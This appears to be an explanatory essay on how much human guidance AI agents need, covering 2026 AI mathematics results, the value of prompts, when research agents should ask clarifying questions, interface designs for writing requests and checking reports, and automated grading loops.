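In the mathematical results of 2026, people's contributions ranged from little more than a problem statement to, in one case, an expert guiding the search. In August, an Anthropic employee with no mathematical training asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that all the zeros of a certain function that matter for prime numbers lie on a single line. According to Anthropic, Claude tried 650 ideas and none worked. When the employee told it to try again, it coordinated about 60 subagents for a day and a half. It didn't prove the hypothesis, but it raised the known minimum share of zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%.

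Most of the employee's other messages were encouragement, such as "keep going". Anthropic thinks this helped Claude overcome its initial doubt that it could make progress. Encouragement is a very basic kind of help with method, and a model that keeps going by itself wouldn't need it. The method hints Claude gave its subagents weren't always right either. Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026) includes the transcript of a subagent that found the suggested route yielded nothing, then reached a result by a different one.

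In September, about ten thousand OpenAI agents took 88 hours to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. There is a dispute over what help the agents got from people. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who was working towards the same result, says that OpenAI started its run after hearing of his progress. OpenAI says its investigation ruled out any influence from the prompts he had typed into its coding agent. Even if the agents got no mathematical ideas from him, news that a famous problem is within reach helps in choosing what to attempt.

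OpenAI then released results on 372 open problems in October. It said most came from a single prompt to a single agent (reported in Dent 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking in ChatGPT Pro. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) note in *On mass-produced math* that only ten of the proofs come with their prompts, so outsiders can't check whether the other prompts contained hints.

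The model had about 4,000 problems to attempt. It fully solved 63% of the 372, or about 6% of the total. Most of the rest presumably had clear statements too, so knowing exactly what to prove was usually not enough for it to find a proof.

People had also contributed to the method long before anyone wrote a prompt. One of the October results, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, excludes zeros from part of the region where they might have been. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), the mathematician Alexander Dunn calls the proof "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas", and it relies partly on techniques that he and Maksym Radziwiłł pioneered. A user doesn't have to explain a method that the agent can find in published work.

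An expert did help with the most famous proof. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. In his account, as summarised by MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he began in an easier mathematical setting, then steered the search towards one where he might be able to combine two ideas. Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. We can't tell how much Alpöge's guidance was worth without a run in which Claude had only the statement. But the case is a reason to think that, as agents improve, help with method keeps its value longer on the hardest problems.

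People can also help after the agent has finished, so a short prompt doesn't always mean that they did little. In an earlier test on problems that mathematicians had solved but not yet published, OpenAI staff chose the best of a few attempts for some of the problems.

### A conjecture is a specification someone has already written

A famous conjecture is an unusually good specification because mathematicians have stated it precisely and anyone can copy it into a prompt. Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics for Lean, already contained a carefully checked statement of the Riemann hypothesis, so specifying the task took almost no effort. Software also did most of the review. Reviewers used separate tools to confirm that Alpöge's roughly 17 million lines of code ended in that statement, and several checking programs accepted the proof.

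Less famous problems often have no ready-made statement in Lean. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the October results, but when Leech and colleagues wrote about the results four days later, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A proof checker will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement, much as a report can cite every source correctly but cover the wrong age group.

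Mathematicians want a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that they can understand, but even the formal statement doesn't include that requirement, so Lean can't test for it. According to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, the AI proof would fill about 60,000 pages, and Alpöge released it without a paper explaining it in ordinary language. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a real proof must give people insight and understanding. Even someone who rejects this definition of proof can agree that understanding is part of what mathematicians hoped for.

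A user can put a wish of this kind into words. In a post about *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, Willison (2026) notes that researchers at Anthropic who used Claude to look for weaknesses in cryptography told it they were "not looking for low hanging fruit". That line describes the result they wanted and leaves the method open. But someone still has to judge whether a finding is hard enough or an explanation is clear.

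The student has no vetted statement of what a good review of school start times must contain. She could copy the selection criteria from a published review and decide in a few minutes which ages and study designs to include. But those criteria wouldn't specify what her thesis needs, and no program could confirm that the finished review provides it.

### If the agent remembers earlier work

An agent with access to a user's past projects could infer some of her preferences, so she wouldn't have to state them each time. Jahani and colleagues deliberately used models without memory, so their results don't cover this. In Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment, 13 past choices predicted a person's new choices slightly better than her written instructions did, which is some indirect evidence that past behaviour is informative.

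In several runs, Gusev and Bernal Neira told the agents to judge relevance by Bernal Neira's research interests, relying on his public record rather than a private memory. They gave his name and a short description of his field instead of a long list of preferences. The agents could infer those preferences from his published work, but a student writing her first review has no such record.

Memory lowers the measured value of a prompt even when the user's information matters as much as before. Suppose the student has done several projects on teenagers, and her agent now guesses the age range correctly 95% of the time instead of half the time. Stating the age range in her prompt is now worth only 0.07 bits instead of one bit. The other 0.93 bits come from the memory, whose contents she supplied through earlier requests and corrections. If she deletes the memory or moves to a different agent,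 stating the age range is worth one bit again.

A prompt can also become worth more. If her next project is about university students, an agent that expects teenagers might choose the right age group only 5% of the time. Telling it about the change is then worth 4.3 bits. When the agent has memory, she can leave out her usual preferences but has to be more careful about exceptions. She can only do that if she knows what the agent assumes.

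What an agent remembers also depends on how carefully the user reviewed its earlier work. If the student accepted two reports without noticing that they included eleven-year-olds, the agent could conclude that she wants eleven-year-olds included. And memory can't supply preferences she hasn't formed yet.

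## When should an agent ask questions before or during its work?

The student doesn't have to think of everything in advance if the agent asks clarifying questions, which are meant to fill gaps in her request. If it asks what to do with eleven-year-olds, for example, she only has to recognise the choice and make it, rather than foresee that it would come up.

Suppose that in the example with ten requirements, she takes one minute to answer a question and three to think of a requirement and write it down. If the agent asks about all ten, she spends ten minutes answering and 30 reviewing the report, for a total of 40 minutes, compared with 60 if she writes the full request herself. The agent may also ask about requirements she wouldn't have thought of.

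Reading a wrong report takes longer than answering a question. If a wrong guess would lead to another 30-minute review, a one-minute question is worth asking whenever it has more than about a 1 in 30 chance of preventing that review. But a report depends on dozens of small choices, and the agent would guess most of them correctly, so it needs some way to decide which ones to ask about.

### When one answer reveals others

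Preferences tend to be correlated, so a single answer can tell an agent about several of them. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026) model this mathematically in *When to Ask a Question*. Each user has n preferences, with two options each, and belongs to one of two groups. Users in one group start with the first option on every preference, and users in the other start with the second. Each preference then flips with probability p, so individuals can differ from their group. In the paper's travel example, the groups could be people on a tight budget and people who want luxury, either of whom may make an exception.

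The agent knows the sizes of the groups and the value of p, but not which group the user belongs to, and it can't ask her directly. It asks about k of her preferences, fills in the rest with its best guesses, and gets B of them wrong. Her utility is

U = n − k − B

Answering a question burdens the user as much as a wrong guess does, which cancels the benefit of settling the preference it asks about. Asking is therefore worthwhile only if the agent also learns about her other preferences from the answer.

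Suppose sleep scientists and education researchers both ask for reviews of school start times. Each person has ten preferences, each of which matches their group's with probability 0.9. If the groups are equally large and the agent asks nothing, it gets half the preferences right, for a utility of 5. If it asks one question, it can guess the other nine preferences from the group that the answer suggests. Each guess is right with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so the expected utility is 9 × 0.82, or 7.38.

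| Share of users in each group | No questions | One question | Two questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 5.00 | 7.38 | 6.56 |
| 70% and 30% | 6.60 | 7.38 | 6.79 |
| 90% and 10% | 8.20 | 7.38 | 7.02 |

Once the larger group makes up more than about 80% of users, the agent does better on average by asking nothing and treating everyone as a member of that group. Asking is also pointless when preferences are only weakly related to one another. With equal groups and ten preferences, asking one question is worthwhile only if p is below one-third.

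More questions are useful when the agent has more left to guess and a moderately strong expectation that the answers could overturn. With 30 preferences, an 80/20 split and p still at 0.1, expected utility is 22.2 with no questions, 23.8 with one and 24.2 with two. A single answer that points to the smaller group might be an exception, and a second answer helps the agent judge whether it is.

### Who loses when the agent guesses

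The averages in the table don't show the large difference between the groups. Suppose 90% of users are sleep scientists and 10% are education researchers. If the agent asks nothing, a sleep scientist gets a utility of 9 and an education researcher gets 1. If it asks one question, both get 7.38. Each education researcher gains 6.38 from the question and each sleep scientist loses only 1.62, but an agent that maximises average utility doesn't ask, because sleep scientists outnumber education researchers nine to one.

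In the model by Castro and colleagues, people with unusual preferences protect themselves by telling the AI more. Here they depend on the agent to ask about their preferences, and the rarer those preferences are, the less reason it has to ask. The student therefore has another reason to state where she differs from most people.

Park and colleagues also consider an agent that gives extra weight to the users it serves worst. It may hedge by choosing some options to suit one group and some to suit the other. A research agent could do the same by covering both teenagers and younger children, though the student would then have more to read. As the extra weight increases, the best number of questions first rises and then falls. It can return to zero when the weight is very high, because in this model a user who answers every question ends up with zero utility.

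That last result depends on a question being penalized as much as a wrong guess. Park and colleagues dropped this assumption when they tested the idea on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, setting the penalty for a question at 0.3 of that for a wrong guess. Asking one or two questions was then worse than asking none, and asking four gave the highest average utility. The best number of questions rose to nine with a fairly strong aversion to inequality and to all ten with a stronger one.

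For research reports the ratio may be even lower, since a question that takes a minute to answer can save the user half an hour of reading. A question can then be worth asking even if the answer reveals nothing else about the user. The model also assumes that the agent knows exactly how preferences are distributed, and that every question takes the same effort for every user.

### Weighing an answer against an interruption

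Dong and colleagues turn the value of an answer into a procedure that a language model can follow. The agent lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability. It works out which action would be best on those probabilities and how good the result would be on average. For each question it might ask, it then imagines the possible answers, revises the probabilities after each one and works out the best action again. The value of the question is

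average result after the answer − average result of acting now

The agent asks the question whose value most exceeds the burden on the user, then chooses again in the same way after the user replies. When no question is worth the burden, it stops asking and acts.

Suppose the agent is 70% sure that the student wants the report to cover only teenagers. If it guesses wrong, she has to read the report again, which takes 30 minutes, so guessing takes up nine minutes of her time on average. The agent should ask, because answering a question takes her only one minute. The agent is also 70% sure which citation style she wants, but she can have a wrong style changed in two minutes. Guessing the style takes up 0.6 minutes of her time on average, which is less than a question would, so the agent shouldn't ask. An agent that asked whenever its confidence fell below some threshold would ask both questions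 or neither.

In guessing games that mixed identifying animals with diagnosing diseases, each question reduced the score by a fixed penalty. With GPT-4.1 and a penalty of 0.01 per question, the procedure scored 14.14, while the best version of asking until the model was confident enough scored 11.49. Dong and colleagues then varied the penalty, using Gemini 2.5 Flash instead.

| Cost per question | Value-of-information rule | Best alternative | What the best alternative did |
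|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 | Asked until 90% confident |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 | Asked until 90% confident |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 | Asked five questions |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 | Asked until 50% confident |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 | Asked nothing |

The alternatives had an advantage because the researchers tried several settings at each cost and kept the best, while the rule needed no tuning. The rule still won at the three lowest costs, but it fell behind at 0.10 and did worse than never asking at 0.20.

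An agent with accurate probabilities shouldn't do worse on average than one that never asks, since it asks only when it expects to gain. This one probably did worse because the model overestimated how much the answers would help. Dong and colleagues found its probabilities less reliable for diseases than for animals, and more points were at stake for diseases. This mistake matters little when questions take little of the user's time, but it leads the agent to ask too many questions of a user whose time is valuable.

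The procedure is also harder to apply to research than to a guessing game. The experiments used closed questions and a known set of possible actions, but nobody can list all the reports the student might want. The researchers also told the agent the penalty for asking a question, whereas a real agent would have to estimate how much the student minds being asked, and the tenth question may annoy her more than the first.

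A user can get some of the benefit by adding a line such as "ask me if anything is unclear". In the same experiments, telling the model to ask when it needed to worked better than fixing the number of questions in advance, but this instruction gave inconsistent results and did worse than the more structured methods.

### What research agents ask when they have the chance

*IDRBench* measures how asking questions affects full research reports. Agents receive shortened requests and can ask a simulated user about them. Feng and colleagues ran seven models through the same research process, with and without questions, on 100 tasks from 22 fields, half in Chinese and half in English. An agent could consult the user once while planning, up to three times during the research and once before writing, asking one or two questions each time. The simulated user answered from a finished report that the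 agent couldn't see, and the score measured how closely the agent's report matched it.

Questions raised the average score by 6.39 points out of 100, from about 69 to 76.

| Model | Exchanges while planning (limit 1) | During research (limit 3) | Before writing (limit 1) | Gain in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.08 | 3.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.24 | 5.0 |
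| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.75 | 1.78 | 0.17 | 5.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.96 | 1.88 | 0.26 | 5.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 1.59 | 0.82 | 6.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.72 | 0.29 | 0.07 | 8.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.00 | 2.84 | 0.78 | 11.0 |

All the models usually asked something while planning, and most asked little before writing. How often they asked varied most during the research. Models that asked more often didn't reliably gain more. Grok gained eight points from about one exchange per report, while Qwen gained fewer from three. Llama gained the most, but it also scored lowest without questions, so it had the most room to improve.

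Feng and colleagues tested which stage mattered by running two of the models on 30 of the tasks and letting them ask questions at only one stage.

| When the agent could ask | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 73.7 | 53.5 |
| While planning | 75.8 | 62.3 |
| During research | 75.3 | 57.7 |
| Before writing | 74.3 | 55.2 |
| At all three stages | 78.4 | 63.2 |

Planning was the best single stage for asking questions with both models, even though it allowed only one exchange and research allowed three. It brought nine-tenths of the full gain for Llama but less than half for Gemini, so the later questions were worth asking with Gemini. As in the experiment on school timetables, the simulated user had no preferences to discover. But the agent changed as it worked, and it may have needed to see some of the evidence before it could ask useful questions.

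The replies were long, averaging 103 to 127 tokens per exchange on the English tasks, or about 225 words per report across the seven models. The briefs that professionals wrote for an AI in the study by Petridis and colleagues had 346 words, so being questioned may not save the student much typing, but it saves her the work of deciding what to mention. A real person might answer more briefly than a language model, and nobody timed the answers.

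Scores dropped for one report in five. Some of these drops may be chance, because the same agent can write quite different reports on the same task, and the comparison doesn't separate that variation from the effect of the questions. Others may have happened because the agent asked about the wrong thing or gave an answer too much weight. The score measures agreement with one particular report, not whether the facts or citations are right. In a small check, two real users answered Gemini's questions on ten tasks, and the average score rose from 71.3 to 76.8. The simulated user's answers raised it to 78.4.

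### Gaps that agents miss or fill without asking

The agents in *IDRBench* had a separate step in which the model considered whether to ask a question. Without such a step, agents seldom ask. Wen and colleagues sorted the reports from their reduced questions by whether the agent had asked for more information, stated an assumption and carried on, or shown no sign of noticing a gap. The agents had not been told that a question might be incomplete. The table shows the range across the three benchmarks for questions from which the researchers had removed all the details.

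| Agent | Asked | Stated an assumption | Showed no sign of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 0–1% | 13–51% | 48–87% |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | 13–18% | 8–33% | 55–74% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 1–2% | 6–18% | 80–93% |

GPT-5.4 asked clarifying questions most often, but mainly when a request obviously lacked detail. When only the scope was missing, it asked in fewer than 2% of cases, and the other two agents never did. Scope is also the detail that the three researchers in the same study most often left out of their own questions. A request for "studies of students" looks complete, so nothing in it prompts the agent to ask which students.

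In three of the four kinds of reduced question, reports that stated an assumption lost more of their score than reports in which the agent noticed nothing. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents notice a gap mainly when it is large, and large gaps do more damage, so the comparison doesn't show that stating assumptions is harmful. A line near the top such as "I took students to mean ages 5 to 22" could save the student from checking 120 references in a report she can't use, which the score doesn't measure.

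The researchers tested only agents whose searches they could inspect, so closed commercial products may ask more questions. They argue that developers should train agents to distinguish what more searching could resolve from what only the user knows.

Training agents simply to ask more questions may backfire. In *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to work with simulated users on mathematics, coding and writing. When they encouraged it to ask more clarifying questions, its results got worse on all three. They had more success training it to draft a response, predict the user's reply and revise the draft before showing it. Learning to predict replies reduced the number users had to send by 8% in coding and 17% in writing, and the results improved.

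A research agent that worked this way might notice, before the student spent half an hour reading, that it had missed a requirement she had stated. It couldn't predict a preference she had never hinted at. Zeng and colleagues point out that revising based on a guess about such a preference would only make the agent overconfident, and that it should ask instead.

### Questions at the start, a plan to edit, or questions along the way

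An agent can check its guesses with the user by asking questions before it starts, showing her a plan to correct, or stopping at a decision during the work to ask. Invented figures can illustrate the effort each takes when the agent would otherwise get two of the student's ten requirements wrong. Reviewing a report takes her 30 minutes, answering a question takes one, reading a plan takes three and writing a correction takes three. Answering a question during the work takes an extra five minutes, because she has to leave what she is doing and later work out where she was.

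| Design | Effort before the report arrives | Total with reviews |
|---|---|---|
| No contact until the report is done | None | 66 minutes |
| Questions about all ten requirements at the start | 10 minutes | 40 minutes |
| A plan that reveals both wrong guesses | 9 minutes | 39 minutes |
| A plan that reveals only one of them | 6 minutes | 69 minutes |
| Questions about the two doubtful requirements during the work | 12 minutes | 42 minutes |

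If she learns of both wrong guesses before the report, the choice of design changes the total by only three minutes. A plan that reveals just one of them is worse than no plan, because she has to read and correct it and still read two reports.

Questions at the start take the least attention from the user, because she is already at the screen and thinking about the task. They also give her ideas. *Interaction As Intelligence Part 1* (Ye, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of a research system called Deep Cognition, in which eight of 13 graduate students mentioned that the system had brought up aspects they hadn't expected. One said of a clarifying question that it "did contain aspects that I had not thought of before". But if only two trials meet all her requirements, the agent has to search before it can ask which requirement to relax.

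An editable plan takes almost no effort when the agent has guessed well, because the user just reads it and presses a button. That ease also lets her approve a plan without reading it, as users of coding agents do with permission requests, and she can correct only the choices it shows. A write-up of a 2025 talk on Gemini's research mode, published by the conference organiser AI Engineer, includes a plan for a report on small nuclear reactors. The plan's main steps are researching websites, analysing the results and creating the report. A plan that general would not show the student that the agent was going to count eleven-year-olds as teenagers.

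An agent that asks questions during its work can ask about whatever its search turns up, but the user has to be available to answer. If the student has gone to a seminar, the agent must either wait for her or guess.

Deep Cognition comes close to this design. It asks questions when it meets ambiguities, shows its reasoning as it goes and lets the user pause it at any point. Each student worked with it on their own question for up to 30 minutes, then rated the report. The reports averaged 4.1 out of 5, compared with 2.5 when the system worked without their involvement. But the students also gave the same questions to Gemini's research mode, and its reports averaged 4.3. Up to half an hour of involvement brought Deep Cognition roughly level with a product that took far less of their time. They still rated Deep Cognition's results as more worth the effort, at 4.5 compared with 4.1, so people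 may value the control for its own sake. The study had only 13 participants, so none of these differences is very certain.

The students took part readily when the question needed clarifying, when they knew of a source the system should read, and when the system had to choose which pages to pursue. They preferred to leave it alone while it reasoned or summarised pages. An agent that asks for help only when it has to choose a direction would suit them better than one that reports every step.

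Users also need to know enough to give a useful answer. On 22 difficult web-search questions, Deep Cognition got 9 right alone, 10 with help from people with a middle-school level of knowledge, and 16 with help from graduate students. Each group had only four people, but the pattern makes sense. A student new to sleep research could say which ages she wants to cover, but she might not know whether to trust a trial that measured sleep with diaries.

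### How current products do it

According to OpenAI, ChatGPT's deep research may ask clarifying questions before it begins, shows an editable plan, and lets the user interrupt the run. In February 2026, OpenAI added the ability to edit the plan and redirect a run, according to release notes reported by MacRumors (2026).

With an interrupt button, the student has to watch for drift herself. If the agent could ask her questions while it worked, she would have to come back only when it needed her.

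Google relies on a plan, which appears after the user submits her request, with one button to edit it and another to start the research, according to Google's *Use Deep Research in Gemini Apps*. The report then usually takes five to ten minutes. Developers who build on the same agent must switch on "collaborative planning" to get a plan. Otherwise, the agent starts work at once. Someone who uses Google's agent through another company's product may therefore never see a plan.

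Anthropic's version gives Claude the most freedom at the start. Once the user turns on Research and asks her question, Claude begins to search the web and any connected files, according to Anthropic. The launch announcement, *Claude takes research to new places*, describes Claude running a series of searches that build on one another and deciding what to investigate next. This takes the least effort from the user before the report arrives, but any wrong guess is more likely to end up in the finished report.

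If a product lacks a step, the student can write it into her request, as one researcher did in the study by Petridis and colleagues. For example, she could ask the agent to list its assumptions before it starts, and to stop and consult her if it finds fewer than ten trials. The agent may overlook these instructions, as it may overlook any instruction in a long request, but they take only a minute to write.

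## How can interfaces make requests easier to write and reports easier to check?

The time the student needs to state a requirement or review a report depends partly on the interface. If a designer shortens one of these tasks, the student has a reason to change how much time she spends on the other. In Case 2 of the ten-requirement example, with 20-minute reviews, stating each requirement takes three minutes. Her best choice is then to state none, and she spends about six minutes on corrections and 38 on reviewing. If a better request form cuts the three minutes to one, she should state all ten requirements, which takes ten minutes and reduces her reviewing time to 20 minutes. A tool that speeds up only the second review gives her a reason to keep the request short.

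### Spending longer on writing and less on checking

The best experimental evidence of such a shift comes from essay writing. In *Who Thinks First?*, Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) asked 398 people to argue for or against a four-day working week, using summaries of four sources. Without AI help, everyone then judged eight AI-written passages about the same sources. Half the passages contained errors.

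One group could have a chatbot write text for them from the start. Another group could use only a tutoring mode until their own draft stated a position and gave at least one argument for it.

| Average minutes | Chatbot from the start | Own argument first |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the essay | 23.3 | 28.0 |
| Judging the passages | 22.2 | 17.4 |
| Total | 45.5 | 45.4 |

The second group judged the passages faster, with no significant difference in overall accuracy. Another group was due to get the chatbot's writing help after similar delays, regardless of what they had written. They spent about as long on the essay as the group that had to argue first, but took 2.9 minutes longer to judge the passages, so waiting alone probably doesn't explain the result. This comparison is weaker because Su and colleagues recruited the group later and 34 of its 94 members never received the writing help.

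The student might also check a report faster if she had already worked out what she thinks and what she is looking for. But these participants wrote essays rather than requests, and the passages they judged weren't answers to their own prompts. The people who had to argue first also sent the AI more than twice as many messages as those with the ordinary chatbot, so they didn't put their extra early effort into a single request.

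### Making short prompts harder to send

In *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership*, Joshi and Vogel tried to get people to write longer prompts by making short ones harder to submit. People wrote prompts for short stories while a gauge filled up as they typed. They could submit immediately once they reached 150 words, but with fewer they had to hold down the submit button for up to a minute or move a slider up and down up to 225 times.

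In the first experiment, 29 people tried an ordinary button and both of these designs. In the second, 30 other people did the same, but an AI also suggested additions whenever they stopped typing. It phrased these suggestions as questions, such as how two of the characters had become friends.

| Median | Ordinary button | Hold the button | Move the slider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words, no suggestions | 15 | 35 | 49 |
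| Words, with suggestions | 19 | 155 | 150.5 |
| Sense of ownership (0–100), no suggestions | 28.3 | 41.0 | 47.5 |
| Sense of ownership (0–100), with suggestions | 39.5 | 59.1 | 49.4 |

Both designs lengthened prompts and made people feel more strongly that the story was theirs, but they also increased effort and frustration. Suggestions added more than 100 words to prompts when combined with the delay or the slider, but made no significant difference to length with the ordinary button. They also did not significantly increase the sense of ownership, which was more closely related to mental effort than to prompt length.

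With suggestions, the typical prompt was almost exactly 150 words long, the length at which the nuisance ended, so some people were probably writing to fill the gauge. Everyone also used the ordinary button first, so practice may explain part of the increase in length. The stories matched the longer prompts more closely, but Joshi and Vogel didn't test whether the stories were better or quicker to check.

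A word gauge would work poorly for research requests, because the student could fill it with background and still forget the age range. Su and colleagues' system used a better trigger, checking the draft for a position and a supporting argument instead of counting words. A research product could similarly check a request for the ages, outcomes and kinds of source, and ask about whichever was missing, much as an agent asks clarifying questions.

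### Reusing old instructions

A user who has made similar requests before may only need to find her old instructions. *Promptile* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a browser extension that searches a person's past chats for instructions that worked, such as a preferred format or a way of analysing a paper. It offers them as fragments that the user can insert, edit or delete. Sixteen students read one humanities paper with the extension and another with ordinary ChatGPT, with its memory switched on.

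| Average | Promptile | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Characters typed | 51 | 92 |
| Characters in the final prompt | 206 | 177 |
| Seconds spent on input | 146 | 137 |
| Turns | 1.9 | 2.7 |

Wan and colleagues report a statistically significant difference only for typing. The prompts were about 29 characters (roughly five words) longer, but that difference could be due to chance.

Students typed a little over half as much but spent no less time on their prompts, because they had to choose fragments and remove the ones that didn't fit. This supports the earlier point that typing is the smallest part of the effort of specifying a task. Students also reported less frustration, and Wan and colleagues think selecting instructions in advance is more pleasant than repairing a prompt after a bad answer. The drop in turns fits that explanation but is uncertain with so few people. The study measured how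 well students thought they had done, but not whether they had understood the papers or noticed errors in the answers.

### Checking from overview to detail

Staged checking starts with the questions that could rule out a whole report and moves to details where something looks doubtful. The student might first look at the ages in all the studies, then at the studies behind the main conclusion, and finally at the exact passages that support it.

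*VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of this kind for food scientists. It answers questions using a database of facts that software extracted from more than 155,000 papers. The user first sees a short summary of the retrieved evidence and a map that connects foods, chemicals and diseases. The answer appears once she ticks a box to confirm that she has reviewed the evidence. She can open a group on the map to see individual facts, and open a fact to read the sentence it came from. Names in the answer link to their place on the map. If the system searched for the wrong thing, she can correct the search and run it again.

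The evidence comes before the answer because five people who tried a plainer version read the answer first and then looked through tables for entries that agreed with it. One accepted an answer after checking "a couple of strings of information".

Six people with food-science experience then used VArify on three questions each. One doubted a claim that blueberries contain curcumin, opened the source, and found that researchers had injected curcumin into the berries. The same person noticed that the system had searched for "pulmonary heart disease" instead of heart disease, corrected the term, and got more useful results. But another participant found the delayed answer confusing, and two sometimes overlooked the box that revealed it.

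Lee and colleagues observed how people worked and asked them to rate the experience. They didn't measure time or workload or compare VArify with another interface, and they planted errors only in the test of the plainer version. So the study shows how people can trace an error, but not whether VArify helps them find more errors or find them faster. Lee and colleagues also point out that nothing on the screen will alert a user to a fact missing from both the search results and her own knowledge. The student, for example, would get no warning about a trial that she has never heard of and the agent didn't find.

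In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) present a tool of the same name that displays the web pages an agent relied on, with the agent's search filters still in place and the relevant passages highlighted. This saves a lot of searching, since only a quarter of the agents' steps in 96 web tasks mattered for checking the answer. The researchers timed fourteen people checking eight answers, half of them wrong, using HANSEL for four and ordinary links and activity logs for the others.

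| | Links and logs | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Average time when the person's final answer was right | 168 seconds | 130 seconds |
| Right final answers, all tasks | 75% | 82% |
| Right final answers when the agent was wrong | 61% | 68% |
| Confidence (1–7) | 4.8 | 6.1 |

The increases in speed and confidence with HANSEL were statistically significant, but the improvement in accuracy wasn't. People using it failed to correct the agent in about a third of the cases where it was wrong, and some checked only that the agent had taken the expected steps. Each task also had one short answer, such as the saving from a museum membership, while a research report contains hundreds of claims.

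### Links to evidence and displays of changes

A link from each claim to the exact passage in its source saves the student from searching the whole paper, as she would have to with an ordinary citation. Some claims have no citation of their own because their source is cited a few sentences earlier. The checking method in *DEER* (2025) traces these claims to the earlier source, then tests whether it supports them. *EvidenceLens* (2026) arranges claims and evidence in a grid to help readers find unsupported or contradicted claims, though its developers have only proposed a test of this. *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* describes a 2026 design that shows the evidence for a claim in ranked order so the reader can stop when she has seen enough.

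For a second draft, the student mainly needs to know what changed. Highlighting added and deleted text helps, and the writing tool *DimSteer* (2026) uses it to show changes the user didn't ask for. But a raw text comparison can mark a whole section as new because the agent moved it, and a change from "13" to "11" in the age range is easy to miss. *Making Revisions Understandable* (2026), a survey of research on revision, contrasts this kind of comparison with methods that match passages by meaning. For a literature review, the most useful display might be a short list of the studies, numbers and conclusions that changed.

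This would matter for research agents because their revisions often damage parts of a report that were right. Even if an interface shows the damage, users may not look at it. In a test of the writing tool *TreeWriter* (2026), one participant said highlighted changes saved time and effort, but many said they often accepted the AI's suggestions without looking closely.

### Acceptance criteria that run automatically

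Software can also check a draft before the user sees it. The user writes acceptance criteria, the tests a result must pass, along with the request. Nowicki and Bhat (2026) describe this process in *Outcomes*, a guide to Anthropic's agent platform. The agent writes a draft from a description of the task. A separate AI grader, which can't see the agent's reasoning, checks the draft against the criteria and lists the failures. The agent revises, and a fresh grader checks everything again. According to Anthropic's *Define outcomes*, the loop ends when the draft passes or the rounds run out, with a limit of three by default and at most 20. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, offers a similar loop.

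The guide's example task was a brief on the economics of fast chargers for electric cars. The agent had to cover seven topics, including demand charges (fees based on peak power use) and the finances of a named company. The criteria were more specific, requiring a figure for demand charges and the company's profit or loss from its own annual or quarterly report.

The grader rejected the first draft because it had no figure for demand charges and took the company's loss from a news site. It rejected the second for citing a press release that the company had filed with the regulator. The third draft passed, and the whole process took about 13 minutes. Without the grader, a person would have had to read two faulty drafts and notice that the second cited a filed press release rather than an annual report.

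The final brief still had two faults that the grader missed. The criteria required every quotation to support its claim, but the quotation for the company's loss is a table heading that doesn't contain the loss. The criteria also required the most recent report, but the agent used results for 2024 in a run from May 2026, when later reports should have been available. A pass therefore means only that the grader found no faults, so the user should still check a few of the most important claims herself.

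How the user words the criteria affects how well the grader checks the brief. Nowicki and Bhat warn that a grader told to check whether a brief "covers demand charges" can approve the brief after skimming it and finding a paragraph on the subject. Requiring the grader to find a specific figure makes it look for evidence.

### What software can test

Requirements with a definite answer are the easiest to check automatically. In *CompareDR* (2026), an automated check found a source from September 2024 in a report that was supposed to use only material from before May 2024. Another check found that a report on removing alcohol from wine had used evidence about one technology to support a claim about another.

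| Requirement for the student's review | Who can check it |
|---|---|
| Length, publication dates, working links, exact quotations | An ordinary program |
| Ages of participants, type of study, whether a passage supports a claim | An AI grader, with the student checking a sample |
| Whether the search missed important studies | A program for studies already on a list; otherwise someone who knows the field |
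| How much weight each study deserves, whether the argument helps her thesis | The student or her supervisor |

Even simple checks can go wrong. *Logical AI OS* (2026) describes an audit of a program that tested whether answers followed instructions. Its checks of length and forbidden characters were largely reliable. But of the 94 violations it reported that depended on an answer's structure, 49 were false alarms, caused by errors such as failing to recognise a numbered list. If an agent automatically revises its draft whenever a check fails, a false alarm makes it change a draft that was already right, and the revision may introduce an error.

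AI graders do better with yes-or-no questions. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) tested them on research reports and found that their agreement with people was between 0.72 and 0.76, where 1 is perfect. Agreement fell by about 20 points when the graders could also give partial credit. So an AI can probably check whether every study reports ages more reliably than it can grade how well the review describes its samples. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found that AI judges and people agreed closely on factual questions but diverged on questions that depend on someone's situation. Whether the review helps the student's thesis depends on her situation.

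### From one line to a usable brief

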